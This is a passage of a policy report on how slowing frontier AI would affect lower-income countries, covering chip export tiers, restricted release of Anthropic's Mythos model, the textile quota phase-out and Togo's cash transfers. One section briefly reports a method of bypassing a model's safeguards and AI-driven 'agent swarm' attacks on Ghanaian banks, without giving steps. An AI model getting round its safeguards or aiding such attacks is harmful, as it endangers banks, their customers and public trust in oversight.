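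The war caused most of the recent rise in fuel costs. The IMF expects oil to average almost $96 a barrel in 2026, 41% more than in 2025, mainly because the Strait of Hormuz is closed. A pause in AI would do little to lower fuel costs for an oil importer such as Kenya.

### Three countries under a gradual slowdown

Suppose, as an invented example, that AI investment gradually falls to a fifth below what it would otherwise have been. As a result, phones and other electronics become 20% cheaper, and governments pay 0.25 percentage points less interest on their market debt. Each country imports electronics worth 1% of its GDP.

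The electronics exporter sells AI goods worth 15% of GDP, and imported parts make up half of their value. It has market debt of 10% of GDP. The indebted importer sells no AI goods and has market debt of 25% of GDP. The mineral producer has market debt of 5% of GDP and exports minerals worth 25% of GDP. AI accounts for 5% of world demand for those minerals, and each 1% fall in demand lowers their price by 2.5%, because mines are slow to cut output.

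| Effect on yearly income, % of GDP | Electronics exporter | Indebted importer | Mineral producer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost export income | −1.50 | 0 | −0.63 |
| Cheaper electronics | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Lower interest payments | +0.03 | +0.06 | +0.01 |
| Net effect | −1.3 | +0.3 | −0.4 |

The exporter loses most. Its loss is larger than the 0.8% of output that the World Bank's most optimistic estimate implies it would lose in a year without any growth from AI. The real loss would be smaller if its factories could make something else. Viet Nam, for instance, assembles many phones, and cheaper memory would help it sell more of them. The importer gains mainly because its people can buy phones again. It saves little on interest, even with a large debt.

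The mineral producer would gain if less than about 1.7% of its mineral went into AI, instead of 5%. For cobalt, the share may well be that low.

Kurtenbach reports that the IMF's forecasts already assume the boom in AI demand will moderate, and they still show world growth rising from 3.1% in 2026 to 3.4% in 2027. Part of that recovery depends on the Strait of Hormuz reopening, but the forecast suggests a gradual slowdown in the boom need not cause a recession.

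### A sudden fall

A collapse in AI investment could hurt all three countries. The large cloud companies are spending more than they earn and borrowing the difference. Chipmakers invest in AI developers, which then promise to buy chips. Data-centre builders borrow against long leases that tenants may be able to end early. If one large company stopped building, others might be unable to repay their loans. The BIS compares the boom with British railways in the 1840s and the internet bubble of the late 1990s. In both cases, investment in a useful technology outran its returns, and the reversal caused a recession.

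If American share prices crashed, poorer countries would lose export orders and, often, access to loans. American companies make up about 64% of a leading index of world shares, so investors everywhere would have losses. Frightened investors usually sell risky assets, including the bonds and currencies of poorer countries.

That could turn the indebted importer's gain into a large loss. Suppose American rates fall by one point but the risk premium rises by three. Refinancing a fifth of its debt would then cost an extra 0.1% of GDP in the first year. If its currency also lost 15% against the dollar, its dollar debt would grow from 25% to 29% of GDP even with no new borrowing. Governments that borrow mainly from official lenders at fixed low rates would have less to refinance, though a weaker currency would still make their dollar loans harder to repay.

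A pause could set off such a collapse. The BIS thinks companies are spending so much partly because they expect only a few winners. A law that stopped the race at once, as the Sanders–Casar bill would, could cut these companies' value as soon as investors began to believe it would pass, long before any company cancelled a chip order.

A crash could also happen without a pause, and the longer companies borrow to outbuild each other, the more debt could go bad. This is a reason to slow investment early and gradually. But announcing the date of a limit well in advance might lead AI companies to rush to buy chips before it, as importers rushed to buy goods before the American tariffs of 2025 took effect. That would make memory even scarcer for phone buyers and cause exporters' orders to fall more steeply afterwards.

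## Chip export tiers and restricted model releases

Governments and developers have already limited who may have advanced chips and the strongest models, which offers a way to test the entrenchment argument. None of these measures was a pause, but enforcing one would require the same tools, including chip licences, lists of approved customers and rules on what developers may release.

### Three tiers of countries

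On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the US Commerce Department published the Framework for AI Diffusion. Its stated purpose was to stop chips from reaching countries of concern through third countries, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2025) explains. The framework required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere, but relaxed that requirement to different degrees for three groups of countries.

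Tier 1 consisted of the United States and 18 allies, which faced almost no limits. All are rich, and none is in Africa, Latin America, South Asia or Southeast Asia. The United States would normally refuse exports to Tier 3, which consisted of Macau and 22 countries under American arms embargoes. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists them. Eight are African, including the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Sudan, Somalia and Zimbabwe, and the others include Cambodia, Haiti and Afghanistan. All other countries were in Tier 2, so India, Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines shared a category with Switzerland and Poland.

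The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security set a cap for each Tier 2 country, measured in total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, then the standard AI chip, does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a total processing performance of about 15,800. The cap for 2025 to 2027 was 790 million, or about 50,000 H100s.

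Few lower-income countries would have come near the cap of 50,000 H100s. Running that many takes about 70 megawatts around the clock, and buying them would have cost more than a billion dollars. A university in Accra could also have bought up to about 1,700 a year with only a notification, and these would not have counted towards Ghana's cap. India, with its large data-centre projects, was the lower-income country most likely to reach the cap.

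The rule's treatment of cloud companies is better evidence of entrenchment. A company based in a Tier 1 country could apply for a general authorisation to build data centres in Tier 2 countries without counting against those countries' caps. It had to keep at least 75% of its computing power in Tier 1 countries and no more than 7% in any one Tier 2 country. Microsoft could therefore have built in Lagos without using Nigeria's quota, while a Nigerian competitor placing a large order would have needed a share of it.

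The caps never took effect. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. It also promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. So the rule shows whom its designers favoured, but nobody can measure the effects it would have had.

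### What has replaced the tiers

The United States now restricts chip exports to some countries and makes agreements with others. In November 2026 the Commerce Department proposed requiring licences for chips going to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026). The aim is to stop Chinese customers from renting data-centre capacity there. China called the measure economic coercion that disrupts global supply chains, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026).

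None of the five is a lower-income country. But a start-up in Cambodia or Laos is more likely to rent servers in Singapore than to buy its own, and would probably pay more if chips there became scarcer.

Pax Silica, the cooperative side of the policy, is an American-led group that coordinates supplies of chips, minerals and other inputs to AI. India joined in February 2026, during its AI summit, and in November it signed a further declaration with the United States and eight other countries (Deccan Chronicle, *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026)). The money involved is small so far. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) describes a proposed fund of $250 million and says it is unclear how the partners will finance and monitor it.

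India went from a capped country to a partner in 13 months. Its huge market, many engineers and long rivalry with China gave Washington reasons to negotiate. The Congo might be able to bargain with its cobalt. Malawi has much less to offer, and bilateral deals could leave it worse off than a published cap that applied equally to every country in its tier.

### Who received Mythos

Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American developer Anthropic, is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Pradhan (2026), writing for an Indian defence institute, reports that it found more than 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser after a single instruction. Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6 found 22 in a similar study and needed human guidance. Instead of releasing Mythos to the public, Anthropic gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they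 could repair their software before attackers had an equally capable model.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use Mythos |
|---|---|
| Early April | About 50 partners, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorganChase |
| End of April | British banks as well |
| 2 June | Anthropic announces about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including India |
| 12 June | The US government bars all foreign nationals from the newer Mythos 5 |
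| 26 June | Some "trusted" American firms regain access |
| 30 June | The government lifts the order, but only certain American organisations get Mythos back |

Anthropic chose its partners by how many people a successful attack on their software would harm. It estimates in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. That is a sensible way to use scarce access, but a bank that serves only Ghana, with about 35 million people, could not qualify on those grounds. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Brings Its Most Powerful Mythos AI Model to India* names seven of the countries in the June expansion, and India is the only lower-income one.

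People in excluded countries get the same protection as everyone else when a partner fixes widely used software such as Firefox, provided they install the update. They don't benefit when the flaw is in a local bank's own system or in an old program that nobody maintains.

The June order was much blunter. It covered Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a related model Anthropic had already released publicly, and it applied to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it had to switch both models off for every customer to comply. Its older models stayed available. The company believed the government was reacting to a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards, and said other public models could find the same minor flaws, though it had an obvious commercial interest in that view.

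For almost three weeks, a release restriction cut off access to a model that people around the world were using. Indian IT firms are especially vulnerable to rules based on nationality. Tata Consultancy Services, for instance, has agreed to give Claude, Anthropic's family of models, to 50,000 of its employees in 56 countries. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality.

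Rich allies lost access too. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the European Union's cybersecurity agency was cut off, while the American companies Cisco and Dragos kept access to an earlier preview. Information Age's *Australia regains Anthropic's Fable AI but not Mythos* reports that Australian agencies still lacked Mythos after the order ended. In June the divide was between Americans and everyone else, so the episode supports the entrenchment argument's claim about leading countries more clearly than its claim about rich and poor ones.

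Other developers have also limited releases. Washington asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at first, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

### How governments outside the group responded

Indian officials treated Mythos as a threat to the financial system before they had access to it. Kapoor and Zutshi write that CERT-In, the country's cybersecurity agency, issued a warning about frontier models, and that the central bank and the markets regulator began coordinating their defences in late April. On 20 May, NITI Aayog's website listed an article titled *Mythos wake-up call*.

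India also asked for the model, and a few unnamed Indian organisations were among those given access in June (Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026)). The American order came ten days after Anthropic announced the expansion. In mid-July India's IT secretary, S. Krishnan, was still negotiating with Anthropic and the US government. Meanwhile CERT-In had set up a "war room" to test software with other models, which offered 60–70% of Mythos's capabilities, according to IANS's *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026). It is not clear how officials measured that percentage. If it is roughly right, India lost some capability by being left out but could still do much of the testing.

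Indian commentators disagree about whether to ask for access at all. Kapoor and Zutshi think other countries should have seen the order coming, because an American company must obey the White House however many customers it has abroad. *The fear around Mythos is also self-serving AI hype* argues that pleading for a proprietary American model gives up digital sovereignty and won't improve India's defences, which would do better with open-source tools. That is realistic for India, which has the engineers to do it, but a central bank with three security specialists probably needs a finished product from someone else.

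### The security case for restriction

Poorer countries have good reasons to want dangerous AI capabilities withheld, even from themselves. The IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026) says attackers currently have the advantage, because a model can find a flaw faster than an institution can repair it. The IMF expects emerging and developing economies to be disproportionately exposed, since attackers look for weak defences.

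The World Bank's figures support this. Among the emerging and developing economies with the highest financial-sector risks, 77% have weak cybersecurity capacity, compared with 12% of high-income countries, according to *World Bank reports high cyber risks in emerging economies* (2026) in The New Statesman, a Ghanaian newspaper. The 77% covers only the riskiest economies, so the gap between all poorer and all rich countries may be narrower. Banks in these economies tend to be well capitalised, with a median ratio of capital to risky assets of 18.2% across 1,415 banks in 2024, more than twice the international minimum. Capital helps a bank absorb losses from a theft, but it does little for customers who can't reach their money because the payment system is down.

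In November 2026, outages in Ghana hit banking apps and the text menus that people with basic phones use to move money. The Bank of Ghana blamed "agent swarm" attacks, according to GhanaWeb's *BoG uncovers 'sophisticated' cyber-attack behind banking disruptions* (2026). The New Statesman's *Bank of Ghana prioritizes containing AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) reports that some institutions recorded more than 200,000 attempts to enter their systems in about a day. The central bank says deposits are safe. The number of attempts is a poor measure of the damage, because automated probing takes little effort and most of it fails. The reports also don't establish that the attackers needed a frontier model, so withholding the newest models might not have prevented the outages.

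Delay helps only if defenders use the extra time. Anthropic expected in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. It also thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers will need the best defensive tools, but its two rounds of partners included about 200 organisations, at most one in a thousand of those. Most of the rest, including nearly every bank and ministry in lower-income countries, had to rely on repairs by others. The IMF likewise doubts that temporary containment can replace durable defences.

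A restricted release could protect poorer countries better if regulators and developers chose partners that serve many institutions. A regional cybersecurity centre, or a company that supplies software to 30 small African banks, could pass the benefits to institutions that would never qualify alone. Adding partners would weaken security somewhat, because each one is another place from which the model could leak.

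### The supply of open-weight models

During the June shutdown, some of Anthropic's customers switched to other developers' models. The start-up Lindy moved all its Claude traffic to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, and Chinese open models took the top four places on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models (Lakshmi T (2026), in *Explained*). These models trail the best closed ones by some months, but they are the main alternative for a country that American firms can't or won't serve, and no government can switch off a copy that a hospital in Accra, for example, has already downloaded.

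Few developers supply open models. The World Bank found that the share of notable new models that are open has fallen since 2020. Most of the strongest open models are now Chinese, so the question for poorer countries is how each form of slowing would affect Chinese companies' ability and willingness to keep releasing them.

Developers could still publish models below a training limit that covered every country. If the limit bound only American firms, Chinese developers could overtake them, and anyone could download the Chinese models. Washington would be unlikely to allow that and would probably tighten chip controls to prevent it. The rule proposed in November is already a step toward tighter controls. Chinese developers that lost rented computing power in Malaysia would train fewer or smaller models, so some users in Africa would have less to download.

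Limits on release are the greater danger to open models. A developer can vet a closed model's customers, watch for misuse and withdraw access, but can't do any of this after publishing the weights. A regulator worried about cyberattacks would therefore ban open release first. The 2025 rule instead required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but exempted published weights, as JD Supra's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping New Rule Restricting Exports of AI Chips* explains. But the rule predates Mythos, and advocates of restriction most want to prevent an open model with the same abilities.

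China could also reduce the supply of published models. Kapoor and Zutshi describe Chinese controls on the computing power for frontier models. Companies that publish their models to win users while they are behind may also stop once they catch up. As an alternative, India has proposed sharing low-cost models and its public digital systems with more than 45 countries, according to Bharadwaj of the think tank Gateway House. India's models are well behind China's in general ability, but they may suit some users better because developers built them for Indian languages and cheap hardware.

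### Which kinds of slowing widen the gap

In this invented example, a model that greatly improves a bank's cyber defences is ready in January 2027, and open-weight developers can match it a year later.

| Rule | Bank in Boston gets it | Bank in Accra gets it | Accra's extra wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | January 2027 | January 2027 | None |
| Only vetted American firms may use it | January 2027 | January 2028, as an open model | 12 months |
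| The same, and open release is banned | January 2027 | When the rule ends | As long as the rule lasts |
| Nobody may train it | When the ban ends | When the ban ends | None |

Rationing access to chips and models widens the gap between richer and lower-income countries, though open models limit how much. A ban on training more advanced models doesn't widen the gap and lets countries that are behind catch up, but it also leaves a bank in Accra without the better defence those models could provide.

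A firm can hold on to its customers, and its market power, without a better product. If a training ban allowed open release, free models would reach the limit and push down the leaders' prices. The leaders would keep their brands and business contracts, but poorer customers could leave. Under vetted release, approved firms would earn money and gain experience with models their competitors couldn't use. Indian IT firms that lost clients to American consultancies this way might not win them back when the rule ended.

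Of the ways to slow AI, a moratorium on data centres would probably entrench today's firms most. Companies that already owned data centres would face no new competitors and could charge more as demand grew. Open models would help little, since users also need chips to run them. If the moratorium came with an export ban like the one in Sanders's bill, most lower-income countries couldn't build their own data centres either. A tax on deployment would do the least harm of this kind because all models would stay on sale to everyone, although large firms could more easily afford the paperwork.

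Real policies would combine these measures. The Sanders–Casar bill, for instance, might narrow the gap during its pause and then protect the firms that obtained charters.

### What lower-income governments have asked for

Lower-income countries have had little say in any of this. In 2024 a UN advisory body found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, belonged to none of seven prominent international AI governance initiatives outside the UN, and that seven rich countries belonged to all of them.

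The India AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, was the first of the main series of AI summits to be hosted by a lower-income country. Earlier summits, starting in Britain in 2023, had focused more on safety. India's message, in Bharadwaj's summary, was that poorer countries need not choose between "digital colonisation" and digital isolation. The summit's declaration came with a voluntary charter on spreading access to computing power, data and models, but the charter commits nobody to supply them.

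Poorer countries have used their many votes at the UN to seek help with AI and a say in its governance. More than 140 states co-sponsored a Chinese resolution on building AI capacity in developing countries, which the General Assembly adopted in July 2024. In August 2025 the Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which every member state can take part. Secretary-General António Guterres has asked for a $3 billion fund for skills, data and computing power in developing countries, which is what the five largest cloud companies spend on AI in a little over two days.

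These requests are for access, money and a place in the discussion, not for slower frontier AI development. That is some evidence against the preparation argument, since the governments it is meant to help have put other things first. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because diplomats negotiate for what they think they can get, and technology ministries attend these meetings more often than labour ministries. Call-centre workers in Manila and data labellers in Nairobi might have asked for something else.

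The US Commerce Department controls much of the access to chips and models through its licences. Neither the panel nor the dialogue can decide who gets access, and a lower-income government that wants a different decision has to negotiate with Washington on its own, as India did.

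## The ten-year end of textile quotas

Like chip licences, earlier trade rules determined which poorer countries got work from rich ones. For more than 40 years, the United States and western Europe limited how much cloth and clothing other countries could sell them. In 1994 they agreed to lift these limits over ten years, so poorer exporters had a decade to prepare for a shock with a known date. Some ended up with more jobs than before, while others lost over a quarter of theirs within a year.

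### How quotas created jobs in poorer countries

The Multi-Fibre Arrangement, signed in 1974, let importing countries set a quota for each product from each exporting country. It extended earlier quotas that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Clothing and Textile Trade with China and the World*, began as a short-term measure to help American and European firms adjust to foreign competition.

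The quotas also spread factories to poorer countries. When manufacturers in Hong Kong, Taiwan or South Korea reached their limits, they opened factories in countries with unused quota or bought from firms there. The Korean company Daewoo trained 130 workers for a new Bangladeshi firm, Desh, and many of Desh's employees later started their own firms (Fakhruzzaman 2025, *Four Decades in the Global Apparel Value Chain*).

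A quota protected these factories by making rival goods more expensive. In July 2003, the right to ship a dozen knitted men's shirts from China to the United States cost $32.50, or $2.71 a shirt, according to *Making the Cut* (Staritz 2011). Suppose such a shirt costs $5 to make in China and $6.80 in Lesotho (both figures are invented). The American tariff of 19.7% adds about $1 to the Chinese shirt, but Lesotho pays no tariff. With the quota, the Chinese shirt costs the buyer about $8.70, so Lesotho gets the order. Without the quota, the Chinese shirt costs about $6, and Lesotho loses the order.

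### Most of the change came on the last day

Under the 1994 agreement, each importing country had to return textiles and clothing to ordinary trade rules in four steps. UNCTAD lists the minimum share for each step, and the WTO says these were shares of each country's 1990 trade.

| Date | Share of trade freed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| January 1995 | 16% | 16% |
| January 1998 | 17% | 33% |
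| January 2002 | 18% | 51% |
| January 2005 | 49% | 100% |

The importing countries chose which products to free from quotas at each step, and they could count goods that had never had a quota. The first step therefore freed virtually nothing that was under quota, according to the US Congress's audit office (GAO, *Textile Trade*, 1996). The American schedule left 89% of the clothing products that had been under quota in 1990 until the final step, which American importers and retailers called "the cliff". Staritz reports that quotas still covered more than 80% of American clothing imports and more than 70% of the EU's at the end of 2004. The remaining quotas did grow each year in the meantime.

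The economic models described earlier favour gradual adjustment. The timetable looked gradual on paper, but in practice it gave ten years of notice before a sudden change. American officials told GAO that the timetable was meant to give American companies time to modernise, and the United States had originally asked for 15 years. Exporting countries wanted faster change. In March 1995 their alliance called the American plan commercially not meaningful, according to SUNS's *Developing Nations Criticise US Textiles Integration Pace* (1995).

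In May 1995, the United States published the date when each product would become free of quotas. A factory owner in Dhaka could therefore look up, almost ten years ahead, when the US quotas on Chinese shirts would end. Other importing countries had published only the first step of their schedules when GAO reported.

### Winners and losers after 2005

In *Testing the theory of trade policy*, Harrigan and Barrows compared American import prices for products with and without binding quotas. Prices of the restricted Chinese goods fell by 38% in 2005. Prices of unrestricted goods hardly changed, so a general fall in clothing prices can't explain the drop.

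*China's Experience Under the Multifiber Arrangement (MFA)*, by Brambilla, Khandelwal and Schott, used a new database of how each country fared under the American quotas. It found that the quotas held China back more than other countries, and that in 2005 China's exports surged while those of nearly all other regions fell.

Bangladesh became the world's second-largest clothing exporter, although many economists had expected it to lose from the end of the quotas. Fakhruzzaman cites a 2004 forecast of a significant drop in its exports, and others who thought that Mexico and the Caribbean would gain because they were close to American shops. Mexico lost sales. The table uses Staritz's figures, with the African export totals calculated from each country's share of the region's exports.

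| | Exports, 2004 | Exports, 2005 | Exports, 2008 | Clothing jobs, 2004 | Clothing jobs, 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | $7.9 billion | $8.0 billion | $13.4 billion | no yearly count | no yearly count |
| Cambodia | $2.4 billion | $2.7 billion | $4.0 billion | 270,000 | 284,000 |
| Kenya | $310 million | $300 million | $270 million | 32,000 | 28,000 |
| Lesotho | $490 million | $420 million | $370 million | 54,000 | 40,000 |
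| Swaziland (now Eswatini) | $190 million | $170 million | $130 million | 28,000 | 16,000 |

The evidence on Mauritius is less clear. Its exports fell by 17% between 2003 and 2005, and many Asian-owned factories that served the American market left. By 2008 its total exports in dollars were back to about their 2004 level. But American records show that its sales there fell by 62% from 2003 to 2008, and European records show a fall of about 19% in euros from 2004 to 2008, so the recovery may partly reflect exchange rates or poor data. Locally owned firms did better than foreign ones by selling more expensive clothes to Europe.

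*Sewing Success*, a World Bank study by Lopez Acevedo and Robertson, covers jobs and wages in nine countries. Between 2004 and 2008, clothing employment rose in Bangladesh, India, Pakistan and Vietnam and fell in Honduras, Mexico, Morocco and Sri Lanka. Clothing jobs usually paid more than other work open to the same people, and this premium mostly grew in countries that gained orders and shrank in those that lost them.

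The effects of the job losses differed by country. Mexico seems to have absorbed its displaced workers into other industries, but Honduras did not, and wages there fell as well. Sri Lanka's exports rose while its clothing jobs fell, because its firms moved to more valuable products that needed fewer, better-trained people. The World Bank's *Jobs, Wages, and Exports Post-MFA Phase-out* notes that women in particular lost jobs there. The Philippines could face a similar problem, since its call-centre industry also hopes to move to more valuable work and could succeed while many of its workers lose their jobs.

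### What exporters did with the decade

Bangladesh built more of its own supply chain. In 1994 the government began paying a cash incentive on clothing exports made from local yarn and fabric, and investors built spinning and knitting mills in response. Knitwear grew from 13.5% of clothing exports in 1990 to 48.3% in 2004. Local mills came to supply about 80% of the fabric for knitted clothes but only a quarter of the fabric for woven ones, largely because a viable weaving mill cost at least $35 million, compared with $3.5 million for a knitting mill.

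The coming end of quotas may not have prompted any of this. The EU let Bangladeshi clothes in duty-free only if the country also made the fabric, so the mills would have been worth building anyway. Two other important policies dated from the 1980s. One let exporters import materials duty-free, and the other let them buy materials on credit against a foreign customer's order. The credit policy allowed people with little capital to start factories, which helps explain why Bangladeshis own so much of the industry.

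Cambodia's industry grew from about 20 factories in 1995, when the countdown began, to 219 in 2004, so investors built nearly all of them knowing when the quotas would end. Most were foreign-owned. Under a 1999 deal, the United States raised Cambodia's quotas each year if working conditions improved, and the ILO inspected the factories. The increases reached 18% for 2004. This reward ended with the quotas, but the government and the factories kept the inspections because foreign brands valued them as protection against scandal. The World Bank thinks better working conditions may have given Cambodia a competitive advantage.

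Investors also moved into Lesotho late in the quota phase-out. After the United States removed tariffs on African clothing in 2000, Lesotho's clothing sales there grew to about seven times their 1996 level by 2004. Many of its factories belonged to Taiwanese companies, which kept their buyers, designers and suppliers abroad. Firms that had come for the quotas left when the quotas ended. Like the hypothetical call centre in Nairobi, these factories may have been worth building even though some soon closed. The workers, most of them unskilled women, gained a few years of wages but little that would help them find other work.

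### What helped some countries keep their orders

Tariff preferences alone did not prevent exports from falling. Lesotho paid no American tariff in 2005, yet its exports to the United States fell by 14%, while Bangladesh paid the full tariff and sold 21% more. The preferences may still have kept some factories open, since Staritz reports that the decline in Lesotho, Kenya and Swaziland paused after the firms that had come because of the quotas left.

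Exchange rates also mattered. African currencies rose against the dollar, which made production there more expensive in dollars, while Bangladesh kept its currency fairly stable and sometimes devalued it. Low wages helped too, but they explain only 13% of the differences in export growth according to Lopez Acevedo and Robertson's summary, or about a third according to the World Bank's article on the same study.

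The World Bank attributes much of the rest to preparation and policy, including government support for the industry, who owned the factories and how far the factories moved into more valuable work. That is plausible, but a comparison of nine countries can't separate policy from size, location or luck. Economists may also see good policies more easily in countries they already know gained. Local ownership doesn't explain everything, since Cambodia gained with mostly foreign owners.

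Fakhruzzaman ran a regression on Bangladesh's exports from 1976 to 2018 and credited world demand, the quota system, a stable exchange rate and the government's policies. But the policy variable is switched on for every year from 1984, so it also picks up any other lasting change that began around then, such as the spread of skills from Desh.

### A second delay

The quotas did not quite end on schedule. In June 2005 the EU agreed new limits on some Chinese clothing until the end of 2007, and the United States followed with limits from 2006 to 2008. In 2006 the American limits were 500% larger than the 2004 quotas for the same products, and the EU's were 200% larger. The new limits slowed the growth of China's exports without reversing it, and gave its competitors up to four more years of partial protection.

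Cambodia benefited because more than 40% of its sales to the United States were in products that the new limits covered. Its factories employed 83,000 more people at the end of 2007 than at the end of 2004. The government prepared a strategy for the industry in 2005 but had not carried it out when Staritz wrote. Then the limits expired as the financial crisis cut demand. In 2009 clothing exports fell by 19%, and by the end of that year the industry had lost 71,000 of its 353,000 jobs.

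The crisis and the end of the limits came too close together for anyone to separate their effects. But Bangladesh faced both too, and in 2009 its sales to the EU rose by 7% and its sales to the United States held steady. The second delay mostly gave Cambodia extra years of employment, as the slow spread of AI has done for Philippine call centres.

### Whether the notice mattered

Every exporter had the same ten years' notice, so notice alone can't explain why some gained and others lost. There is also no similar case without notice for comparison. The evidence on timing is mixed. Orders moved when the quotas ended, as the 38% fall in prices shows, though everyone had expected the change. But they could hardly have moved much earlier, because the quotas still limited how much China could sell.

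Owners could build or close factories and mills at any time. Bangladesh built its knitting mills during the ten-year phase-out, though the phase-out may not have been the reason. In Cambodia, much of the adjustment came when the quotas ended. Buyers concentrated their orders, smaller factories closed, and the number of factories employing more than 5,000 people more than doubled between 2004 and 2005.

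I think advance notice that the quotas would end was most useful to people who planned to stay. A Bangladeshi mill owner had a reason to improve the business before competition increased, while a foreign company with factories in several countries could use the same notice to decide when to leave. A government that wants to use extra time well would therefore need to consider who owns its export industry as well as how many people the industry employs.

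### How far the comparison with AI goes

The studies of the quotas are about clothing, so the parallel with AI is an inference from them. Three differences make the textile case more hopeful than a pause in AI is likely to be.

Exporters knew when the quotas would end, and those selling to the United States knew which products would be affected. An AI pause might have no fixed end, and nobody could say in advance which jobs the next models would do. A Kenyan college would therefore have much less information to plan with than a Bangladeshi mill owner had.

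People also kept buying more clothes. World clothing exports rose from $252 billion in 2004 to $366 billion in 2008, according to Lopez Acevedo and Robertson. Demand for customer support may grow too, but software could meet that demand.

The largest difference from automation is that sewing jobs moved from one country to another. When a factory in Lesotho closed, workers in China or Bangladesh made the shirts, so a country that prepared well could gain a larger share of the work. If software takes over the work, a country that prepares better may only gain a larger share of a shrinking number of jobs. Honduras, where displaced workers had few other options for work, may be a better guide to that outcome than Bangladesh.

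Even Bangladesh did not use the time to build an alternative to clothing, which many advocates of preparation hope countries will do. Clothing made up 87% of its exports in 2018, and its 20 main clothing products accounted for 79% of clothing exports in 2019, up from 59% in 2004. Raihan, Bourguignon and Salam (2024), in *Informal Institutions, the RMG Sector, and the Present Challenge of Export Diversification*, still treat moving beyond clothing as a problem to solve. Bangladesh prospered by getting better at the work it already did, which would help much less if machines could do that work.

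## Social protection and development finance: what extra years could buy

In the textile case, company owners did most of the preparing, by building mills or leaving. But only a government can set up unemployment benefits or a national register of informal workers. The argument that slowing frontier AI would give countries time to prepare assumes that time is mainly what governments lack. If they lack money instead, a slowdown would give them more years without enough money to set up these programs.

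### Who has cover now

In low-income countries, three out of four people would receive no benefits if they lost their job, according to the World Bank. Across low- and middle-income countries, 1.6 billion workers have no social protection, and another 400 million would get too little to lift them out of poverty. Most schemes are designed for people with a lasting job at one registered employer. A worker who loses that job often loses her pension contributions and health cover along with her pay.

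Low-income countries spend 1.6% of GDP on social protection, compared with 3.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 6.4% in upper-middle-income ones. Labour-market programmes, which include retraining and help with finding work, reach only about 5% of people worldwide and get 0.25% of GDP.

It is unclear how many people would need help because of AI. The World Bank counts 43 million workers in highly exposed jobs who lack the means to use AI well, and says they make up about 10% of employment in low- and middle-income countries. The two figures can't both be right, because a tenth of the 1.6 billion workers without social protection would alone be 160 million. If 43 million is correct, the share is below 3%, and protecting these workers would cost far less than protecting 10% of the workforce.

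Many more people will need work whatever happens to AI. Over the next decade, 1.2 billion young people in emerging markets will reach working age, and the World Bank expects those economies to create only about 420 million jobs.

### Ten days in Togo

Togo, a West African country of about 8 million people, showed how quickly a government can set up a new benefit. It locked down its main cities against COVID-19 in March 2020, and in early April it launched Novissi, which paid cash to informal workers through their phones. About 90% of the country's workers are informal.

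*Togo's Novissi Cash Transfer* (Debenedetti, 2021) reports that a small team built the programme's platform in 10 days. People applied by dialling a short code that worked on any phone. The system checked their voter card against the electoral roll, which listed the home area and occupation of 3.6 million adults, then sent the money to a mobile account. On the first day people made 3.9 million attempts to register, and the platform crashed. Within a week, nearly 450,000 people had received their first payment.

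By March 2021, Novissi had paid $23.9 million to 819,972 people, or about $29 each. Men received about $19 a month, 30% of the minimum wage, and women about $23. The program cost $33.9 million in total for 2020 and 2021, according to the World Bank's *Togo Social Assistance Transformation for Resilience Program Fiduciary Systems Assessment* (2023), or about 0.6% of Togo's annual GDP.

Novissi depended on systems that already existed. Officials had updated the electoral roll for an election in February 2020, and the number of mobile money users had grown from 83,000 in 2013 to 2.3 million in 2018. The World Bank thinks Togo could move so fast only because mobile money was already widespread. A country without it would have needed years of preparation before it could set up a similar programme in ten days.

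### Choosing recipients by phone

Novissi first paid informal workers in and around the capital, who were not the poorest people in the country. In late 2020 the government wanted to reach poor villages, but it had no register of household incomes. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes and tests a substitute that researchers offered.

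They started with other researchers' satellite-based estimates of wealth for every 2.4-kilometre square and used them to pick the 100 poorest cantons, Togo's smallest districts. Then they surveyed about 10,000 phone users and trained an algorithm to predict living standards from patterns of phone use. They applied it to the phone records of 5.7 million people, 70% of the population, according to the World Bank's *Prioritizing the poorest and most vulnerable in West Africa* (2021). People in the chosen cantons qualified if their predicted spending was below $1.25 a day.

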